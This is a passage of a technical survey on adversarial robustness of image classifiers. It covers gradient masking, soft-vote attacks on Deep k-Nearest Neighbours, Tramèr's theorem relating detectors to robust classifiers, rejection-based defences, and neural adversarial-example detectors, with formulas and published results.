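| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random activations | stochastic | 0% |
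| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and border | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards more probable pixel values | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | swaps the image for a similar generated one | vanishing or exploding | 55% |

The rows don't form a ranking because the datasets and bounds differ. The two defences that did not rely on the effect both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on correctly labelled adversarial examples. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within a bound of 0.031, and the attack results were consistent with its designers' claims.

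Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence masks its gradients. A single large step may work better than many small ones, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. An attack with no limit on the change may fail on some images, even though it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. An attacker without access to the network may do better than one with full access, which should not happen if the second attacker uses that access well.

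### Softening the nearest-neighbour vote

A hard vote is flat between its jumps because only the k nearest stored points count, and they all count equally. To obtain a gradient, an attacker can let every stored point vote with a weight that falls with distance. The share of the vote for class c is then

p_c(z) = Σ_{i in class c} exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖/τ) / Σ_{all i} exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖/τ)

where z is the input's activations, zᵢ are the stored activations, and τ is a temperature that sets how quickly a vote fades with distance.

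In a one-dimensional example with k = 1 and τ = 1, the stored points are cats at 0 and 1 and a dog at 4. The input starts at 2, so its nearest neighbour is the cat at 1.

| Input z | Hard vote for dog | Slope of hard vote | Soft share for dog | Slope of soft share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The hard vote does not register the dog until the input passes 2.5, but the soft share rises from the start, so the attacker can use it to find which way to move the input. At 2.6 the soft share is still below one half, although the real label has already changed, so the attacker should check success with the real vote. With the temperature τ set to 0.1, the soft vote is much closer to the hard one, and its slope at 2.0 is only about 0.0009.

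The layers before the vote already have gradients, and so does principal component analysis, which only multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix. Once the vote also has a gradient, the attacker can backpropagate from the detector's output to the pixels.

The same substitution could smooth Katzir and Elovici's score, which depends on whether the label switches between neighbouring layers. If the soft shares are p at one layer and q at the next, the smooth version of a switch is 1 − Σ_c p_c q_c. For example, shares of 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog followed by 0.3 cat and 0.7 dog give 1 − (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.62. The differentiable score is then 0.62 times the logarithm of the probability of a switch, plus 0.38 times the logarithm of the probability of no switch.

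*ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds an attack from soft shares of this kind. It takes the nearest stored points from every class, averages the distances within each class, applies the exponential to each average, and maximises the negative logarithm of the true class's share. *AdvKnn* (2019) instead trains a small neural network to imitate the vote and uses that network's gradients. Wang and colleagues report that their attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet by at least 13% more than *AdvKnn* and an earlier heuristic attack did. They also designed it for attackers who don't know which layers the defence searches or how many neighbours it counts.

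### Attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbours against an attacker aware of the defence. Their attack picked one training image from another class and changed the input until its first-layer activations resembled that image's. If the first layers match, the later layers should match too, and so should the nearest neighbours, but the attack had little success.

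Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, saw that this asks for more than the attacker needs. The input doesn't have to resemble any particular image, as long as enough of its neighbours come from the wrong class. Their attack chooses 75 training images from one wrong class, those closest to the input at the first layer, and minimises

Σ_λ Σᵢ s(‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ), with s(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−4u))

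over changes δ within the bound. Here f_λ gives the activations at layer λ, and η_λ is the typical distance from a point to its 75th neighbour at that layer. A stored image roughly gets a vote if it lies closer than η_λ. The function s softens this rule. An image 0.1 outside the threshold gives 0.60 and one 0.1 inside gives 0.40, where the hard rule would give 1 and 0.

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST, where it had 98.8% accuracy on clean images. Within an L∞ bound of 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's attack reduced accuracy to 88.9%, and the new attack reduced it to 17.4%. With a bound of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. Both bounds are large compared with 8/255, although they are less extreme for black-and-white digits than for photographs. A person might also label a few of the altered digits differently, such as a 4 that looked like a 9 because its top was nearly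 closed.

The defence can also reject inputs with low credibility. Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 would stop most of the attack's images, but 28% of the adversarial examples at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3 would still pass, and accuracy on clean images would fall to 91.2%. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, so one that was might pass more often.

*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) then improved the attack. The earlier version set its 75 images and its thresholds only once, even though the input acquired new neighbours as it moved. The new version recalculates both at regular intervals. It also pushes the input away from images of the correct class, and starts several searches from nearby images of other classes to avoid getting stuck. It replaces the sigmoid s with a ReLU, so the attack gains nothing further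 from a stored image once that image is on the right side of the threshold.

The experiment used the first 100 MNIST images that each system classified correctly and measured the average L2 size of the changes the attack made to them. A larger average means the system was harder to fool.

| System | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Neighbours at the last hidden layer only | 2.10 | 1.52 |
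| Neighbours in features pooled from several layers | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours on an adversarially trained network | 2.68 | 2.46 |

The 2020 attack succeeded on every image. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 1.40 for the plain network and 2.83 for the adversarially trained one. Adding the neighbours to the plain network therefore made it about 25% harder to fool, much less than adversarial training did. Adding them to the adversarially trained network appears to have made it slightly easier to fool, but the gap is small and may be due to the different attacks used on the two systems.

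Credibility did better in this test. The attack needed an average change of 3.39 to produce images with at least about 98% of their neighbours in the wrong class and a credibility of at least 0.275. It needed 4.03 to reach the maximum credibility of 1. Changes this large were clearly visible, and the images began to show features of the target digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good way to filter out L2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove them wrong. Requiring an image to lie among clean examples may therefore add some robustness, separate from any effect of hiding the gradient.

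### Attacks that need no gradient

Some attacks on nearest neighbours don't use gradients. In the mean attack, which Sitawarin and Wagner used as a baseline, the attacker averages all the training images of the nearest wrong class and moves the input towards that average until the label changes. This reduced Deep k-Nearest Neighbours to 13.1% accuracy on MNIST, but the changes were large and visible, with an average L2 size of about 4.4. The L2 version of the gradient attack made changes averaging 2.2 and left no image correctly classified.

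An exact attack exists for classifiers that compare neighbours in pixel space. Yang and colleagues divide the space into cells, each containing the points closest to one stored image. The walls of a cell are flat, so finding the shortest path into a cell with the wrong label is a standard optimisation problem. Sitawarin and Wagner compared this method with their own gradient attack on images of threes and fives. With k = 1, the exact method took 30 hours and produced an average change of 2.48, while the gradient attack took five minutes and produced 2.75. With k = 5, an approximate version of the exact method took 44 hours and produced larger changes than the gradient attack did. The exact method also doesn't work when neighbours are compared in a neural network's inner layers, because cell walls that are flat in those layers are not flat in pixel space.

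An attack can succeed without using the detector at all, as happened with a detector trained on local intrinsic dimensionality, measured at every layer. The detector's designers had tried to attack it by adding this measure to the attack's objective, but never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the attack adjusting the example's distance to its current neighbours, when the best adversarial example would have had different ones.

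So they ignored the detector and attacked only the classifier, searching for examples that it would misclassify with high confidence. Within an L∞ bound of 0.015, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector labelled 97% of the adversarial examples as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The designers had not proposed the measure as a defence, but the result shows that a failed gradient attack on a neighbour-based detector is little evidence that the detector is safe.

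An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer. Lu and colleagues tried this on a version of SafetyNet that checks whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. With transferred examples, 27.2% of real scenes were classified as fake without being rejected. The rate was only 3.7% for a gradient attack that had full access and targeted both the classifier and the detector, and 5.0% for one that ignored the detector.

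Lu and colleagues present these results as evidence that SafetyNet resists attack, but the results match one of the signs of masked gradients. An attacker with full access could have used the transferred examples too, so such an attacker can succeed more than 3.7% of the time. The transfer attacks may have made larger changes to the images, which would explain part of the difference. When the goal was instead to make fake scenes pass as real, the same transfer attack succeeded 1.3% of the time and the gradient attack 16.3%.

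### Does blocking attacks stop a network from learning?

A year after building their detector, Katzir and Elovici argued in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) that targeted attacks rely on the same gradients as training, so a network that blocks the attacks can no longer learn. If they are right, no trainable all-neural system could resist targeted attacks.

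They begin with defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a network with a modified softmax:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is high during training, for example 30, and the network learns large logits to make up for it. When the network is used, T returns to 1 but the logits stay large, so the network gives almost all the probability to one class.

For cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to logit i is Pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the class that the loss treats as correct and 0 for the others. An untargeted attack uses the true class. On a correctly classified image, P_true is almost 1, so the gradient at that logit is almost 0. A targeted attack instead treats the wrong class it aims for as correct. P_target is almost 0, so the gradient at that logit is about −1, which gives the targeted attack a strong gradient to follow where the untargeted attack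 has nearly none.

Katzir and Elovici tested gradient blocking on pairs of MNIST digits. With T = 30, the logits grew about 15 times larger. The untargeted single-step fast gradient sign method failed on most images, but its targeted version worked. The difference surprised them because, with only two classes, moving away from one means moving towards the other.

The calculation is correct, but it proves less than the paper claims. Suppose the logits of a two-class network differ by 10 without distillation and by 150 with it. With distillation, the wrong class has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶, and the untargeted gradient consists of two numbers of that size with opposite signs. Both are too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer rounds them to zero. The targeted gradient is (1, −1). Before rounding, the two gradients differ in size but direct the attacker the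 same way. The protection against untargeted attacks therefore comes from a rounding error, which an attacker can avoid by dividing the logits by 30 before applying softmax.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation can give complete protection against untargeted attacks. Yet they also describe an experiment in which a distilled network misclassified most of the untargeted examples that researchers had built on an ordinary network. Distillation had removed the gradient that leads to adversarial examples, but the distilled network still had them.

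Their argument also applies beyond distillation. Training needs a large gradient whenever the network's answer is far from the label, or the network couldn't correct its mistakes. A targeted attack pairs an image with the wrong label. Because the order of the classes in the network's output is arbitrary, this is like shuffling the classes and starting training again. The loss is high, so the gradient must be large, and removing it would remove the network's ability to learn.

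This overlooks a difference between the two gradients. Training changes the weights, and an attack changes the image. By the chain rule,

∇_θ L = (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ (P − y)  and  ∇ₓ L = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ (P − y)

The gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the image both contain the factor P − y, which is large whenever the label and the network's answer disagree, but their other factors differ. A network can learn if its logits respond to changes in the weights, and it can resist attacks if they respond only weakly to changes in the image. The argument doesn't rule out a network with both properties.

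A classifier can also be robust with a nonzero gradient, as long as its output changes too little within ε to alter the answer. An attack with a bound of 0.07 changed the label given by the two-pixel classifier with logits 5x₁ for cat and 5x₂ for dog. With a bound of 0.04, an attacker can reduce the gap of 0.5 between the logits by only 0.4, so no attack can change the label. The gradient at the original image is the same in both cases, and ordinary training could have produced this classifier.

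If the gap between the top logit and any other changes by at most K per unit of distance, a perturbation of size at most ε can't change the label as long as every such gap is larger than K × ε. In practice, it is hard to keep K small while still separating thousands of varied images, and Katzir and Elovici don't address this difficulty.

Adversarially trained networks are also evidence against the claim. Mądry and colleagues trained one by gradient descent, and Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in it, yet it kept 47% accuracy against untargeted attacks, which are easier for an attacker than targeted ones. Certified networks are also trained by gradient descent, and they have been proved to give the same answer on particular images after any change within ε.

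A narrower version of the argument holds. A defence can't protect a network merely by making its output very confident, because an attacker can always choose a loss that gives a strong signal at the output. Katzir and Elovici suggest training a network normally and then obstructing its ability to learn without harming its accuracy. If this only hides the gradient, an attacker can still use a stand-in for it or transfer adversarial examples from another network.

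### What this means for an all-neural detector

Replacing the nearest-neighbour search with neural layers gives the attacker an accurate gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack will probably look more successful against the new detector than against the old one. Some of that difference will come from a weakness the old detector already had, which its non-neural part mostly hid. To compare them fairly, a builder should first attack the old detector with soft votes, transferred examples and high-confidence examples. If those attacks take longer to run, that shouldn't count in the old detector's favour, because, as Athalye and colleagues put it, a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

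Hiding the gradient can also make a network less robust. The designers of thermometer encoding trained a network that used it on adversarial examples from their own attack. They measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, but an attack that used a smooth stand-in for the encoding reduced this to 30%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no encoding, kept 47%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

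A usable gradient lets the defender train against stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues trained a network to withstand their soft-vote attack, which uses a differentiable version of the hard vote in Deep k-Nearest Neighbours. They then applied Deep k-Nearest Neighbours to that network, keeping the hard vote. On CIFAR-10, they report at least 6.9% more robustness than with ordinary adversarial training when the search is limited to a single layer, and 4.8% more when several layers are combined.

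## How much robustness a detector can add to a classifier

A builder who can train a detector against strong attacks still needs a realistic target. If the best classifier keeps 75% robust accuracy at some bound, the builder needs to know whether a detector could raise that to 80% or to 99%. Tramèr found a way to estimate this from the performance of ordinary classifiers. If computation is unlimited, a system that can reject inputs can withstand changes twice as large as one that can't, but no larger.

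### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's theorem concerns a system f that labels some inputs and rejects others. Suppose f fails to label a share a of clean images correctly, and its robust accuracy with rejection at distance ε is 1 − b. Then there is a classifier g that never rejects, with an error rate of at most a on clean images and at most b under any attack within ε/2. Given an input x̂, g works as follows:

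1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a label, return it.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return the label f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

On clean images g does at least as well as f, because it copies every label that f gives. For attacked images, suppose x is a clean image and g mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of it. There are three ways this can happen:

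- f accepted x̂ and mislabelled it. Since x̂ is within ε of x, f is not robust on x.
- f rejected x̂, and the search found an input x′ that f mislabels. The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′, so x′ is within ε of x. Again f is not robust on x.
- f rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. That region includes x itself, so f rejected a clean image, which counts as an error.

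Therefore, f fails at ε on every image where g fails at ε/2, so g's error rate is at most b.

Suppose images are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and ε = 8. The system f accepts points from −3 to 3 as cats, rejects other points within 8 of the clean cat, and accepts points beyond 8 as dogs. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, f rejects it. The search then covers 0 to 8, where the only accepted points are cats, so g answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, which is more than ε/2, the search covers 1 to 9 and may find a dog.

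Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver corrects errors by picking the nearest valid message, which works only if a single bit was flipped. If the sender sent 000, the receiver correctly reads 001 as 000 but misreads 011 as 111. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and adversarial examples to corrupted ones.

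The classifier g is too slow to run. In step 2, it must find an accepted input whenever one exists, and no practical method guarantees this when f is a neural network. If the input is a CIFAR-10 image, the search space has 3,072 dimensions.

### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier with a robust accuracy of 1 − b at ε/2 can be turned into a system with a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 1 − b at ε. The new system searches within ε/2 of each input for a point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if one exists.

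To see why this works, suppose the classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of an image x, and an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε away. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels x̂, the search around x̂ finds a disagreement at the midpoint, and the system rejects x̂. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof needs this midpoint. It exists for the L∞ and L2 norms, but not if distance is the number of changed pixels, because no image lies halfway between two that differ in a single pixel.

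The system also rejects clean images that lie within ε/2 of a class boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For example, if a classifier has 94% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy at 4/255, the system built from it has 80% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255.

Let A(ε) be the best robust accuracy that any classifier can reach without rejection, and D(ε) the best with rejection, both with unlimited computing time. Together the two theorems give

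D(ε) = A(ε/2)

Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues described tasks on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high error rate under attacks of size ε. A system with rejection must then have at least as high an error rate at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives ε/2 here, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

### A plausibility test

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a detector's results are believable. He imagines two defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 in L∞. Defence B can reject inputs and, at 8/255, has 90% robust accuracy with rejection. In 2022, specialists would have doubted defence A, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Defence B was harder to judge, since many researchers thought detection was easier than classification and had no long-standing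 detector to compare it with. But if the claim for B is true, the theorem implies that B can be converted into a slower classifier that is as robust as A.

Human vision already suggests that robust classifiers are possible, but the theorem shows how to build a specific one from a trained detector. This classifier is too slow to run, but it needs no additional training data and uses extra computation only when it labels an image. That is still an advance, because nobody knew how to gain much robustness that way. The main limit seemed to be data, since adversarially trained networks could reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but did much worse on new ones.

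More computation has helped since then, though mainly during training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points. They used more computation to train a larger network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic.

### Fourteen published detectors

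Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper didn't report robust accuracy with rejection, he estimated it by subtracting three numbers from 100%: the false-positive rate, the share of adversarial examples the detector missed, and the classifier's error rate on clean images. For *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* on CIFAR-10, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. The true figure could be higher, because the same image may count toward more than one of these rates. The calculation needs error rates at a single threshold, so an AUC alone, such as Katzir and Elovici's 0.92, isn't enough.

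The table shows six of the results.

| Detector | Images | Bound | Implied accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| *GAT* | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
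| *A General Framework* | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier better than any known one, usually by a wide margin. The exceptions were a statistical test by Roth and colleagues, which implied 66% against 79% for the best known classifier, and a detector by Jha and colleagues, which implied 30% against 55%. *A General Framework* makes one claim that can't be true. It tested attacks on MNIST of up to 8.9 in L2, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different class, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

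Carlini and Wagner, and Tramèr and colleagues in a 2020 paper, had already completely broken many of the 14 detectors. Athalye and colleagues had also defeated a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. For these detectors, the test explains a known failure rather than predicting a new one.

Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which took no account of the detector. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of worst-case performance. This is a little unfair to designers who claimed only to catch particular attacks, but it shows how far such results are from measuring robustness. Passing the test is weak evidence for a detector's claim, because a false claim can be modest enough to pass.

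### The comparison with current classifiers

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made his comparison. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 RobustBench models, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust of the 98 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy.

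This model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. The technique blocks small variations around a channel's average value before each activation function, so an attacker can't use them. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of the same design without this technique, and it reached 73.71%. Blocking these variations also removes the gradient there, so some of the difference could come from gradient masking.

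To redo the test for defence B, we need the model's robust accuracy at 4/255, which must lie between 75.28% and 93.6%. A straight line between these values gives 84%, but the true figure is probably a little higher, because robust accuracy tends to fall faster as the bound grows. The classifier in Tramèr's comparison lost 3 points for each 1/255 between 2/255 and 4/255, and 5 points for each 1/255 between 10/255 and 13/255. If the model's robust accuracy at 4/255 is about 85%, a claim of 90% is still higher than the best classifier supports, but the gap has shrunk from 11 points to about 5.

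By the same estimate, a builder with a perfect search could use the reverse theorem to turn this classifier into a system with about 85% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, roughly 10 points more than the classifier has alone. Clean accuracy would fall from 93.6% to about 85%. Even without rejection, the robust classifier's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.5% that the best ordinary classifier reaches on CIFAR-10.

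A fair comparison should also match the training data. The 79% classifier was trained without external data, while Bartoldson and colleagues used hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The theorem requires no data beyond what the detector used, so a detector trained only on the 50,000 original images should be compared with classifiers trained on the same images.

Some of the old claims remain implausible even against the newer models. Robust accuracy can't rise as the bound grows, so a model's accuracy at a smaller bound sets a limit for larger ones:

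- Ma and Liu's detector implied a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 2/255. None of the 98 models exceeds 95.3% even on clean images.
- The detector by Lee and colleagues implied 81% at 10/255, and the one by Li and colleagues implied 80% at 13/255. The best model reaches only 75.28% at 8/255.

Classifiers' robust accuracy may also have a ceiling well below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how it grew with network size and with the amount and quality of data, and predicted that it would level off near 90% at 8/255. Three members of their team then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy came to 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else.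 The study was small, and the attacks weren't designed to fool people. If the ceiling is real, though, no detector can reach much more than 90% at 16/255.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem ignores computing time, so it allows for a fast detector at ε even when every equally robust classifier at ε/2 is slow. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, and the theorem doesn't imply that learning a detector for them is hard too. Tramèr thinks it implausible that this construction could give an efficient reduction. A fast detector that matched the slow one would be useful progress. Certified detectors, which have provable robustness, already come within about two points of the reduction's prediction.

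The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The inequality fails for adversarial patches, where the attacker may change anything inside one small area and the size of the attack is the size of that area. If two copies of an image have patches in opposite corners, each copy differs from the original by one small patch, but no single small patch turns one copy into the other. A detector for patches could therefore have a larger or smaller advantage over a classifier.

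### The cost of rejecting small changes

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues argue in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that robust accuracy with rejection is too lenient, because rejecting an image with a tiny, harmless change can be disruptive. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. Their example is CCAT, which trains a classifier to have low confidence in attacked images and rejects any image whose confidence falls below a threshold. On MNIST with a bound of 0.4, CCAT had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5%, but for 99.3% of test images it rejected at least one version changed by 0.02 or less.

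Chen and colleagues therefore require the system to label an image correctly after any change up to αε, and let it reject only after larger ones. Their construction rejects every input within δε of a class boundary. A change of αε must not bring a clean image into this strip, so the image must start at least (α + δ)ε from the boundary. A change of ε must not carry it across the boundary and out of the strip on the other side, which requires a distance of (1 − δ)ε. The best choice makes the two distances equal, at δ = (1 − α)/2, and the classifier then has to be robust at (1 + α)ε/2. Chen and colleagues prove their bound for two classes. For ε = 8/255 it gives:

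| Changes the system may not reject | Bound at which the classifier must be robust | Gain in radius |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4/255 | 2 |
| up to 2/255 | 5/255 | 1.6 |
| up to 4/255 | 6/255 | 1.33 |
| up to 8/255 | 8/255 | 1 |

The first row is Tramèr's reverse theorem, and in the last row the option to reject is worth nothing.

Chen and colleagues also built a practical version, which replaces the perfect search with ten steps of projected gradient descent around each input and rejects the input if the label changes. It needs no stored examples or second model, but it runs a search for every image, so it isn't an extra layer or output. They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation bound of 8/255, using attacks designed for each defence. It reached 57.1% robust accuracy with rejection, compared with 50.0% for an adversarially trained network that rejected low-confidence inputs.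 The 57.1% didn't fall when they counted it as an error to reject an image changed by up to a tenth of the bound.

The search radius was about 1.4/255, much less than the 4/255 in Tramèr's construction. It was chosen so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean images it would otherwise label correctly. With a larger radius, the system would have rejected more.

### Retraining on the test images

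*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines the same rejection rule with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test images, possibly already attacked, before finishing training. The system trains on these images along with the labelled ones, then rejects any input whose predicted label changes within a small radius. In theory, the combination can withstand changes three times as large as transduction alone can, given the same distance between classes. The proof assumes that training finds a suitable model, which it may fail to do.

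On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection and 51.6% when Palumbo and colleagues removed the rejection rule. It is less clear how much rejection adds without transduction. An adversarially trained network reached 44.8% without rejection. They report 63.4% with rejection in one comparison and 45.8% in another, so the gain could be about 19 points or only one.

Palumbo and colleagues noted that their result of 73.9% is below the 79% limit from Tramèr's theorem. The comparison is only approximate because the theorem assumes a fixed detector, while theirs changes with each set of test images. The leading RobustBench classifier now reaches 75.28% at the same bound without rejecting any inputs or retraining, although its network is far larger than theirs.

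## Replacing the non-neural part with neural layers

The systems of Chen and colleagues and of Palumbo and colleagues do extra work whenever they classify, either searching around each input or retraining. A detector made of neural layers needs only one pass through the network. A designer can build one by training an ordinary network to recognise adversarial examples, or by rewriting an existing detector's calculation, such as a kernel or a neighbour vote, as layers that gradient descent can adjust.

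### A small network on a hidden layer

The simplest design comes from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. The detector D is a small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position of an image. It takes the activations Fⁱ(x) of one hidden layer and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that x is adversarial. Metzen and colleagues make one adversarial example x′ from each training image x and minimise the cross-entropy

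−log(1 − D(Fⁱ(x))) − log D(Fⁱ(x′))

over the detector's weights. The classifier's weights stay frozen, so its labels don't change.

They attached the detector to a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.3% accuracy and measured how often the detector was right on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The L∞ attacks changed pixel values by at most 1 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that lowered the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that lowered it below 10%.

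The best place to attach the detector depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best for the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this layer already holds abstract features but still has the full spatial resolution. For DeepFool, a later layer worked best.

Training a detector network can also fail. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the detector was at least 85% accurate in every setting except one, a repeated L2 attack with small changes, where it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on larger changes from the same attack recognised these small ones with 78% accuracy, so the small changes did leave a pattern, but the detector trained directly on them had not learned it.

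It is hard to predict which attacks a trained detector will recognise. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the L2 version of DeepFool was 84% accurate against the fast gradient sign method, while one trained on the fast gradient sign method was only 61% accurate against DeepFool. This suggests training on DeepFool, the stronger attack, but on CIFAR-10 detectors trained on it did poorly against other attacks.

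### Training the detector against its own attacker

Because the detector has a gradient, an attacker can follow it. Metzen and colleagues wrote such an attack themselves. Each step changes the image by

α · [(1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓJ_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓJ_det)]

where J_cls is the classifier's loss for the true label, J_det is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", and σ sets how much the detector counts. If both gradients have the same sign at a pixel value, that value moves by α. If they differ and σ is 0.3, it moves by 0.4α in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

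With changes of at most 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack brought the classifier's accuracy below 30% and the detector's close to 50%.

Metzen and colleagues then used the attack in training. They attacked each image with a probability of one half, choosing σ at random and using the detector's current weights, so the adversarial examples changed as the detector learned. Training could have oscillated as the detector and the attack adapted to each other, but it settled without much tuning. The new detector was more than 70% accurate for every σ they tested.

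That is a clear improvement, but 70% accuracy is weaker protection than it may seem. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, a detector that rejects 10% of the clean ones and only half of the adversarial ones is 70% accurate. The perturbation bound was 1/255, compared with the usual 8/255, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Carlini and Wagner later fooled a detector of this design and its classifier at the same time.

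### A second network that reads the dense layers

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, also leave the classifier unchanged, but their detector reads several of its layers. DLA stands for dense-layer analysis, and a dense layer is one where every output depends on every input. The detector joins the activations of all the dense layers into one list, a, and passes it to a second network called the alarm model:

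h₁ = ReLU(A₁a + b₁), …, h₅ = ReLU(A₅h₄ + b₅), answer = softmax(A₆h₅ + b₆)

The alarm model has five hidden layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 neurons, and its two outputs are the probabilities of "benign" and "adversarial". It needs no stored images. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers has a dense hidden layer of 512 activations, and with an input of that size the alarm model has about 175,000 weights.

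On MNIST, the alarm models rejected 2% of clean images and missed 1% of adversarial examples on average. On CIFAR-10, they rejected 22% and missed 16%. Sperl and colleagues mainly report the f1-score, which combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the f1-score was about 0.73 for both classifiers, which is weak because a detector that rejects every image has an f1-score of 0.67 when half the images are adversarial.

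Each of these alarm models was tested on the same attack it was trained on. Models trained on one of the four other attacks had f1-scores of 0.41 to 0.47 against Carlini and Wagner's. These low scores contradict the claim in *DLA* that the method will most likely detect unknown attacks. Training one alarm model on all the attacks raised the f1-score to 0.74 for one classifier and 0.69 for the other.

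Sperl and colleagues present the classifier's unchanged accuracy as an advantage. They also propose that a human expert examine each input that raises an alarm, which on CIFAR-10 would include more than a fifth of all clean images. An attacker who targeted both the classifier and the alarm model still succeeded on 84.1% of CIFAR-10 images, though with much larger changes. The alarm model takes its input from the classifier's dense layers, so the owner of a classifier without them would have to train a substitute that has them.

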